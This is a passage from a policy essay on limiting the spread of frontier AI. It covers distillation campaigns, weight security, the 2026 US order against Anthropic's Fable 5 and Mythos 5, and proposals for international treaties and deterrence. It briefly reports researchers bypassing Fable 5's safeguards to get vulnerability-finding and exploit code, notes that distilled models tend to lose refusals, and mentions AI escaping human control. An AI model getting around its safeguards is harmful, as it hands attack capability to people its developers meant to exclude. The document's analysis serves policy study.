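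But Alibaba had already trained Qwen on a huge amount of text, which gave it broad knowledge. Distillation added a skill, and could hardly have supplied that knowledge by itself. Even 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. A laboratory that relies on distillation still needs chips and data to build a good model first.

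A model trained on another model's helpful answers, but not its refusals, may gain the abilities without learning when to decline. Anthropic therefore considers distilled models unlikely to keep the original's safeguards (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The new developer could add its own safeguards, so whether the model has any depends on that developer's choice rather than on technical limits.

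### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training, and that when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic told a Senate committee in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges.

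If these figures are right, the campaigns differed greatly in importance. Compared with the number of answers DeepSeek needed for its own distillation experiment, MiniMax collected about 16 times as many and DeepSeek less than a fifth as many. However, outsiders can't check the figures. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Anthropic competes with all of these laboratories and supports export controls on China, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how much any one laboratory depends on distillation.

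DeepSeek had already answered a similar accusation about OpenAI's models in 2025, when it told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. It acknowledged that web pages in its training data might include text written by OpenAI's models. That reply concerned an earlier model and another company's data, so it doesn't settle Anthropic's claims.

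The White House sided with the laboratories in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, in which its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Asia Times, he accepted that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Kratsios promised that the government would share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable, but the memorandum imposed no penalties.

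A House committee had advanced a tougher measure the day before. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the distillers and the networks that sell them accounts. Officials would publish a list and consider adding those on it to the Entity List. The president could also block their property but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because it leaves room to bargain, for example by holding off if a laboratory proves it has stopped. A public finding would also be harder for Beijing or the laboratories to dismiss than an accusation by a competitor.

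### Can companies check who is asking?

Checking accounts one at a time is probably not enough to detect distillation. In Anthropic's figures, 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A company can detect distillation only by comparing accounts and finding the same payment method, the same timing or thousands of variations on one prompt. Closing those accounts has limited effect, because resellers quickly open new ones. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with ordinary customers' requests mixed in.

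American companies also disagree about whom to exclude. Anthropic refuses Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are. Google serves customers in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, while OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its terms. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that Google and OpenAI had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal, but a distiller needs only one good source of answers, so one company's strict checks achieve less if a rival with an equally good model has looser ones.

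The Atlantic Council compares these subsidiaries to those that spyware makers set up in new countries when one government tightened its rules. It recommends requiring AI resellers and business customers to disclose their ultimate owners, and tracking the people who run restricted companies as well as the companies' names. These measures would catch a restricted company that reopens under another name, but not a reseller that uses stolen identities.

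Cooperation between laboratories would also help, since a network that one company bans may still have accounts at another. Laboratories have been slow to share information about these networks because they fear breaking antitrust law. Just Security suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which the agencies told competitors that they could lawfully exchange information about threats.

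Companies can also make their models' answers less useful to distillers. Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* reports that Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model when they look like distillation. Distillers then get weaker answers to train on, but so do honest customers whose requests look suspicious. An anonymous source partly blamed such defences for the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which is slight evidence that they work.

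### What it takes to protect weights from theft

A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model, including abilities the developer keeps from the public. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), listed 38 ways to steal them, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. It proposed five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 should stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them. RAND thought companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need government help to do so.

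Much of what the study recommends is ordinary security practice. A company should keep few copies of the weights, give few people access to them, monitor those people, and have outsiders test its systems by attacking them. It should also keep the weights encrypted as much of the time as possible, ideally even while the chips are using them.

One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the company's network, since model weights are very large files. A model as large as Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief could copy it in a little over six hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company capped all outgoing data at 10 megabits per second, the theft would take 26 days, and somebody would have a good chance of noticing. The cap need not slow the service much, because the model's answers are only text. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind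 in May 2025. They don't stop an employee with physical access to a disk, or a thief who takes a compressed copy from a less careful business partner. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the leading laboratories meet such standards, since most publish almost nothing about it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to help protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

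### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government has also tried to control who may use a model that stays on its developer's servers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to selected organisations for cyberdefence. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

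iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The immediate cause was apparently that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability.

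Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything if every such finding led to a recall. It supported government power to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

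If those tests were fair, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from a Chinese model. The government may have had a larger worry, that a better bypass would turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5. That was reasonable, since Anthropic itself expects somebody to eventually find a bypass that works across a wide range of tasks. But the way the order ended did little to address this. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often, and it promised the government more testing before future releases.

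On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. These were over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked him to lift it. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked what evidence he had and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether Commerce had skipped a legally required review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the kind of letter Commerce had sent did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).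 He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers learned from the order not to rely on American AI, which helped Chinese open models. They treat Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the next day as a response. Z.ai couldn't have built the model overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. Their broader point about reliance is stronger, because a business that loses a model without warning has good reason to keep an alternative that nobody can switch off.

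The order applied to Anthropic, which was already cooperating. The company had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, and a person close to it told Reuters that officials had approved the release. Anthropic obeyed the order within hours. A foreign developer would have had no reason to obey, and a developer that had published its weights could not have withdrawn them.

Such an order could still work on an American company that refuses outside testing. Ten days before the order, Trump had set up a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would happen if a laboratory refused to join, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". That implied threat makes the scheme less voluntary, though the threat would be more credible if BIS published the conditions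 under which it would act. A company that cooperated and still lost access to its customers might also doubt that cooperating had benefited it.

### The control on weights that BIS removed

The United States' AI Diffusion Rule, since abandoned, included a general export control on model weights. It created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries. Published weights were exempt.

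The November 2026 rule on remote access formally removed this control, as Holland & Knight note. Little changed in practice, because leading American developers rarely want to send their best weights to China and thieves would ignore a licence requirement. The control could have mattered for a company that wanted to store its weights in a poorly guarded data centre abroad, because BIS could have made security a condition of the licence. Without it, BIS is more likely to rely on letters to individual companies, like the one to Anthropic.

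### Helen Toner's adaptation buffer

If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, governments can use the time before then to prepare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an adaptation buffer. It begins when a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability and ends when models with the same ability are widely available. During that time, defenders can repair software, train the operators of power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

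Like Pilz and colleagues, Toner stresses that any given AI ability, such as helping to engineer smallpox, keeps getting cheaper. She compares trying to deny people such an ability permanently to running nuclear inspections in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She therefore supports limited delays but opposes permanent denial, which she thinks would be ineffective and a threat to freedom. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting models becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

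The buffer is short, since open models trail closed ones by only 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. A 2024 report on data breaches by the American telecoms company Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch's release to fix half of the critical vulnerabilities that attackers were known to use. If the unfixed share kept halving every 55 days, about a fifth would still be open after 4 months and 7 percent after 7 months. The real figures are worse because the pace slows, and Verizon found 8 percent still open after a year. Defenders also need time to find each flaw and write the patch. A buffer of this length could therefore protect most well-run organisations, but it would leave many neglected systems exposed.

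It looks less adequate in biology. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed far faster than any earlier vaccine, but they were still authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Screening DNA orders could start sooner if the law and the software were ready.

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best practical test so far. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave an early version to a few organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released Fable 5 to the public less than three months later. The defenders' exclusive access was therefore shorter than the measured gap, although Fable 5's safeguards kept most of its hacking ability from the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic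 still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in September. But if the cyber gap held, open models would have matched the spring version between August and November, whatever Anthropic did with its own models.

The June order also cut off the defenders' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, about an eighth of a four-month buffer. They could still use older models, so they didn't lose all of that time.

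At the growth rates assumed earlier, each halving of a follower's compute lengthens the buffer by a little over three months. Staged release and defences against distillation may add weeks or months. Theft can remove the buffer, because the thief starts with the frontier model and defenders may not know about the theft.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together. She also limits the idea to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI system that escapes human control, because society has little experience with machines more capable than people.

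### When a released model becomes more capable

Even a careful test before release can go out of date. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 in December 2024, and V3 solved about 39 percent of the problems in the mathematics competition mentioned earlier. A month later DeepSeek released R1, built by training the same base weights further, which solved 79.8 percent. A certifier that had examined V3 at its release would have badly underestimated what other people could soon do with it.

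Better fine-tuning methods, search tools and software that lets a model work through long tasks can all make an open model more capable after its release, and anyone can try them on any earlier open model. A certifier could keep testing old models with new methods and warn defenders about what it finds, but it could not change the copies that people already have.

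## How could a group of states deal with a state that stays out?

Nobody can recall a published model, but the government of the developer's country could have stopped the developer from publishing it. Other governments therefore have a reason to press that government to regulate its developers. They can apply more pressure as a group, because a state that one country shuts out can usually trade with the others.

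### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states' oversight of civilian AI. To earn a certificate, a state would have to write international standards into its law and show that it can enforce them. The standards might require licences for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and might forbid data centres from serving unlicensed developers.

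National regulators would inspect the companies, and the international body would check the regulators. Trager and colleagues prefer this arrangement because international inspectors inside a leading laboratory could learn its technical secrets and pass them on. A state too small to run its own regulator could ask the international body to inspect companies on its behalf.

Two trade rules would make the certificate valuable. Members would refuse imports that embody AI from uncertified states and would not export chips or other AI inputs to those states.

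Agreements like this often fail because punishing an outsider costs money, while every member benefits from the punishment no matter who carries it out. Suppose each of ten members loses $1 billion of trade a year by enforcing the rules, and the pressure this adds on the outsider is worth $300 million to every member. If all ten enforce the rules, each is $2 billion better off. But any one member would do better still by quietly continuing to trade, since it would save $1 billion and lose only $300 million. If all the members reason this way, none of them will enforce the rules.

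Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with the outsider would then lose its own certificate and its AI trade with the other nine members. If that trade is worth $5 billion a year to the member, it won't risk losing it to save $700 million. States usually have to organise themselves to punish somebody, but under this rule the punishment would follow unless they agreed to change the rules.

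The arrangement's strength depends on the size of its members' market. If members that account for $4.5 billion of that trade leave, a certificate is worth only $500 million to a remaining member, which then gains by not enforcing. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade in this way. They also expect the stricter version to need more political will at the start, and suggest that a small group of states could begin and admit others later.

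### Has this worked in other industries?

The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and finance. In aviation, a United Nations agency audits how well states supervise their airlines but can't punish states that do it badly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessment against the same international standards and can restrict a failing country's airlines. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law before it regained its rating in September 2023. The freeze on new flights apparently put enough pressure on Mexico, whose airlines depend heavily on American passengers.

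Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. This is weak evidence that the audits work, because aircraft and navigation also improved enormously in those 75 years. The Mexican case is better evidence, but a single large market did the enforcing there, so it doesn't show whether a rule that makes every member enforce would work.

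Shipping has a similar system, in which another UN agency audits states and ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fall short. But hundreds of ageing tankers, often under the flags of countries with weak oversight, still carry sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil because large buyers such as China accept the cargo. A ship can keep trading even if most ports turn it away, as long as the ports it needs stay open.

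The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, puts states with weak controls on money laundering on a "grey" or a "black" list. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. That is a very large effect for a list that does not itself impose sanctions, and it occurs because banks and investors become more cautious. Countries on the list tend to have other problems, so the exact figure is open to doubt.

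Governments respond to the FATF. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell, and a state can pass a law without applying it. The FATF therefore also judges whether a country's system achieves 11 practical outcomes, and Trager and colleagues want AI certification to include a similar test.

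The FATF has had much less success with states that are determined to stay out. North Korea and Iran have spent years on the black list without complying. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but over the next two years it did not blacklist Russia, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. The list therefore works best on countries that want foreign investment and have few powerful allies.

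### The Montreal Protocol and climate clubs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. Its members banned imports of the main chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also restricted products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could be exempted from these measures by showing that it followed the treaty's rules. South Korea, which had been expanding its production, joined in 1992, reportedly because it feared for its exports. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

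But two other things helped the trade measures work. Rich members paid into a fund for poorer ones, which mattered to China and India, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a frontier model, so they would lose more by giving one up.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus studied how large a trade penalty has to be to get states to join a climate agreement. In his model, club members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, only coalitions that barely cut emissions were stable. A tariff of a few percent brought nearly every region into a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. At $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff could not keep every region in the club, because the cost of membership rises faster than the carbon price.

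For AI, this suggests that a mild penalty could win support for modest rules, such as testing before release, but a ban on frontier training would need a much harsher one. How much a penalty hurts also depends on how much the outsider sells to members. If a state's exports to members equal 20 percent of its GDP, a 3 percent tariff costs it at most about 0.6 percent of GDP. If following the AI rules cost it 0.4 percent, it would join. If half of those exports went to a rival bloc instead, the tariff would cost at most about 0.3 percent and the state would stay out.

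### What is different about AI?

A ban on importing products made with a particular AI model would be hard to enforce, because customs officers can't tell from a car, for example, which model helped to design it. The Montreal Protocol's members faced the same problem. Customs officers could test refrigerators for banned chemicals, but not goods such as circuit boards, which manufacturers cleaned with the chemicals but which did not contain them. The members considered banning these goods too, and concluded in 1993 that it was not feasible. Much of what AI produces, including software, designs and advertisements, is similarly hard to trace to the model that was used.

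Trager and colleagues mention chain-of-custody audits, which sellers use to track certified wood from the forest to the shop, and techniques for marking digital files. These would help companies that want to prove where their products came from, but a company with something to hide could remove the mark or not mention the model. The import rule would therefore work mainly on AI services that a foreign developer sells openly under its own name.

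Nordhaus's tariff avoids this problem because it applies to all of an outsider's goods, however they are made. But it also punishes farmers and clothing factories that have nothing to do with AI, so it is harder to justify and more likely to provoke retaliation.

A free download doesn't pass through customs, but members could forbid their own companies to use models from uncertified states, and most established companies would probably obey. Those companies would bear much of the cost, because Chinese open models are cheap and widely used, and many businesses would have to switch to something more expensive. A developer that gives its model away would lose less revenue than one that sells access, so losing its supply of chips is probably the more serious threat.

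International trade law is a further obstacle, although Trager and colleagues think members could overcome it. They expect trade restrictions to survive a legal challenge if they reduce the risk effectively. Trade agreements allow measures that protect human life or essential security. A tribunal would consider how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely it restricts trade and whether a milder alternative was available. Members would struggle to show that a restriction is effective if nobody can trace the products it covers. A ban on chip exports would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on cars whose designers used a prohibited AI model.

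Retaliation may matter more than a case at the World Trade Organization. The organization's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, so a state that loses a case can block the result by appealing. China's restrictions on rare earths have already led the United States to suspend the affiliates rule, and China could use them again against a club of states that shut out its AI.

China could also build its own club, offering Chinese chips and open models to any state that declined the American-led certificate. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. They think aligned states could add stricter rules among themselves on top of a global minimum. Rival blocs might then share at least the minimum, but China would still have to agree on what it is.

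### Belfield's offer of chips for safeguards

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states that an international AI agency found compliant could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips. The agreement would restrict chips because they are much easier to stop at a border than AI-designed products. It is modelled on nuclear energy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to send nuclear material to states that don't accept the agency's safeguards.

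The agreement would need few founding members, because the key companies in the AI chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control. Belfield proposes starting with a register of chips, based on reports from just six companies, then adding audits and security features on the chips. Members would begin withholding chips from non-members only in the last phase.

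He expects most states to join once the system exists, because chips improve so quickly that a developer must keep buying new ones to compete at the frontier. States with strict rules of their own would also dislike a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules. But old chips can still train a model as capable as the frontier models of two years ago, and that may be dangerous enough.

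Belfield raises three objections to his own proposal: the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production, it would divide the world into states that may have advanced AI and states that may not, and it could increase tension with China. He replies that export controls already create the incentive to evade, and that little smuggling takes place. He argues that his agreement would at least offer China a way to get chips, which the 2024 controls did not.

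The reply about smuggling is less convincing now, given the Supermicro case and later estimates of how many chips reach China. The offer to China has also become less attractive. The United States has since licensed large numbers of chips for Chinese buyers without requiring China to adopt AI safeguards in return, and Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying American chips. China therefore has little reason to accept safeguards in exchange for chips.

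The offer should work better on rich states without a chip industry, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Belfield thinks they might resent the conditions, but they have no equally good supplier. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. An agency without China could stop developers from moving to a less strict country, but it would leave out the largest group of developers beyond American law.

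It could also take a long time. The nuclear agency was founded in 1957 but did not agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, proposes a much stricter approach, a treaty that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe that such an AI, built with today's methods, would probably escape human control and could cause human extinction.

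A pause by only some states may not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that can also stop non-members.

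| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

A model like GPT-3 would need approval, and one like DeepSeek's V3 would be illegal because its training compute was more than three times the upper limit. The limit on clusters makes the training limits harder to break. At 40 percent efficiency, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, although they could pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days.

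Better algorithms would weaken these limits too. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, three years from now 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

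States outside the treaty would get no AI chips. If one of them seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the threat had gone. A state that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it would still face attack if it resumed dangerous work.

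The most obvious weakness is verification, because hidden data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100s can't be reliably detected. That is 625 times the draft's limit on clusters. At the same 40 percent efficiency, a hidden site of that size could complete a banned 10²⁴ FLOP training run in three days. Scher and colleagues would combine chip tracking with intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers, but say they can't predict how well this would work.

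Inspections would be weakest in the United States and China, the two most important members. The draft gives control to an Executive Council whose first members are these two countries, and the council must agree unanimously to any surprise inspection, so each country could veto inspections of its own sites. The two governments would have to rely on their own spies to monitor each other. Each could still take Protective Actions without the council's prior approval, so the treaty between them would ultimately rest on the threat of sabotage.

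Other states may also ask why two governments should decide for everyone. Scher and colleagues answer that the council reflects who has power over AI, that a small council can act quickly, and that it can expand. These are reasons to think the arrangement might work, more than reasons for other states to accept it. Under the draft, members also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but the state under attack may never have signed that promise. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would reject a claim based on a training run.

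Scher and colleagues reply that states already attack weapons programmes they fear. Israel and the United States reportedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges in 2010 and openly bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Writing the threat of attack into the treaty would make the threat clearer and allow the treaty to limit the use of force. They also accept that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments, but they think letting a handful of people control a superintelligence would be more dangerous.

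As of 2025, they judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to the treaty, and they suggest starting with transparency and adding restrictions as concern grows. The draft would be persuasive to someone who shares their view of the danger, but a government that expects superintelligence to be controllable or far away would see very serious drawbacks and little benefit.

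### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that states would keep a treaty without the threat of force. They think deterrence could come first, without long negotiation. A state that came close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expected sabotage would not try to build the system. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

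A state could escalate its sabotage in steps, first spying on the project, then secretly corrupting its training data or bribing its staff. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles or threaten targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes missile strikes as probably unnecessary. It also argues that governments can't easily protect a project by burying it, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

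*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that such a standoff could arise by default, but finds that it would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage what the other was doing. Both conditions are hard to meet. Unlike a nuclear test, the step from an ordinary AI project to a threatening one may be invisible even to the people working on it. A state with poor intelligence might attack a harmless data centre or miss a dangerous one.

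A large enough prize can also make the risk worth taking. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and the government values success at $1 trillion. Rivals have a 90 percent chance of noticing the project in time and, if they do, an 80 percent chance of stopping it. The project then has a 28 percent chance of success, so its expected value is $280 billion. That is more than it costs, so the government goes ahead. Sabotage alone deters the government only if the overall chance of being stopped exceeds 90 percent. Below that, rivals have to threaten something beyond the project, which makes war more likely.

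Another difficulty is that a government that mistakes secret sabotage for a software bug will fix the problem and try again, without learning that its rivals object. *Superintelligence Strategy* nonetheless counts it as an advantage that training often fails for innocent reasons, because this hides an attack. Rivals could announce their general readiness to attack while keeping each operation secret, but their target would then have reason to suspect sabotage whenever something broke, even if nobody was responsible.

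There is some historical evidence that sabotage can delay a programme. The examples in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* include Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and fifteen years after the attack on Iran's centrifuges, Israel and the United States still thought they had to bomb the country's nuclear sites. None of these cases involved two nuclear powers sabotaging each other and hoping that both would hold back.

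*Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as an alternative to racing but warns that it could become unstable, because better surveillance and computer security may eventually block the quieter forms of sabotage and leave only missile strikes. *Superintelligence Strategy* offers a partial answer. It recommends that governments agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that no state mistakenly attacks a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots. It expects the standoff to give states a reason to accept verification and does not expect it to last for decades.

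These measures would make deterrence safer, but they need much of the trust and access that a treaty needs. If the United States and China could agree on inspections and a shared definition of a dangerous project, they would already have solved some of the hardest problems in the MIRI draft.

### The risk that each design leaves

Jurisdictional certification would have the most effect on companies in countries that depend on trade with member states. It covers civilian AI only, so a certified state could run a dangerous military project without breaking the rules. A state as large as China could tolerate the consequences of staying out, and its developers could keep giving their models to people in member states.

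The Secure Chips Agreement would not cover the chips that outsiders already own or those that China makes for itself. It would also do little about a company that secretly breaks the rules inside a compliant state, unless that state's regulator catches it.

Under the MIRI draft, the main danger would come from hidden clusters and from research that needs few chips. Existing open models would also stay in circulation, and someone could strip their safeguards without coming near any of the treaty's limits. The small fine-tuning run on V3 described earlier would use about 1/4,500 of the compute at which monitoring begins. However, the models available for this would improve much more slowly.

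Deterrence by sabotage is aimed at large state-backed projects and has almost no effect on small groups. For small groups, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes restricting access to chips and dangerous models. A mistaken or badly judged attack could also start a war between nuclear powers, even if the AI project would have failed on its own. The other tools mostly avoid this danger.

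## Do export controls make later cooperation easier or harder?

Most of the international agreements proposed so far would eventually need China to join, and China is the main target of American export controls. The value of the controls therefore depends on whether they make China more or less likely to join an agreement, as well as on the few months' delay they cause. So far they have helped the United States win trade concessions, and they haven't stopped the two governments from talking about AI. But no Chinese developer is known to have promised to be more careful in return for chips.

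### Why controls might help

A government can offer to lift chip restrictions only if it has already imposed them. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement depends on such restrictions, because states would accept inspections in order to get chips.

Controls may also allow more time for safety work. Toner supports limited delays so that defenders can prepare, and officials could use the same months to write safety standards. However, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes American policy as aiming to slow Chinese AI so that the United States has longer to advance its own. If American laboratories spend the extra months building stronger models, standards writers will have more to catch up with.

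In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that denying China chips gives democracies a buffer, which they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it would benefit from the controls even if it never used the buffer to be more careful. Its own policy makes a pause conditional on a significant lead, but doesn't promise to pause if it has that lead.

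A bigger lead might also make the other side more willing to negotiate. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, the former export-control official, said China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. But a government with a large lead has less reason to accept limits on itself. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology. The two countries first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. Much else had changed by then, but this history is little evidence that a lead produces agreements.

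### Why controls might do harm

Chinese officials describe the controls as hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November 2026 rule on remote access "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. A government that sees the controls this way may see proposed safety inspections as another attempt to hold it back.

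Such protests are routine, though. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson, He Yongqian, objected in June 2026 to an earlier American attempt to close loopholes in the chip rules. She too accused the United States of abusing export controls in the name of national security. Less than four months later, Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. The protests show that Beijing resents the controls, but they are poor evidence that it will refuse to talk.

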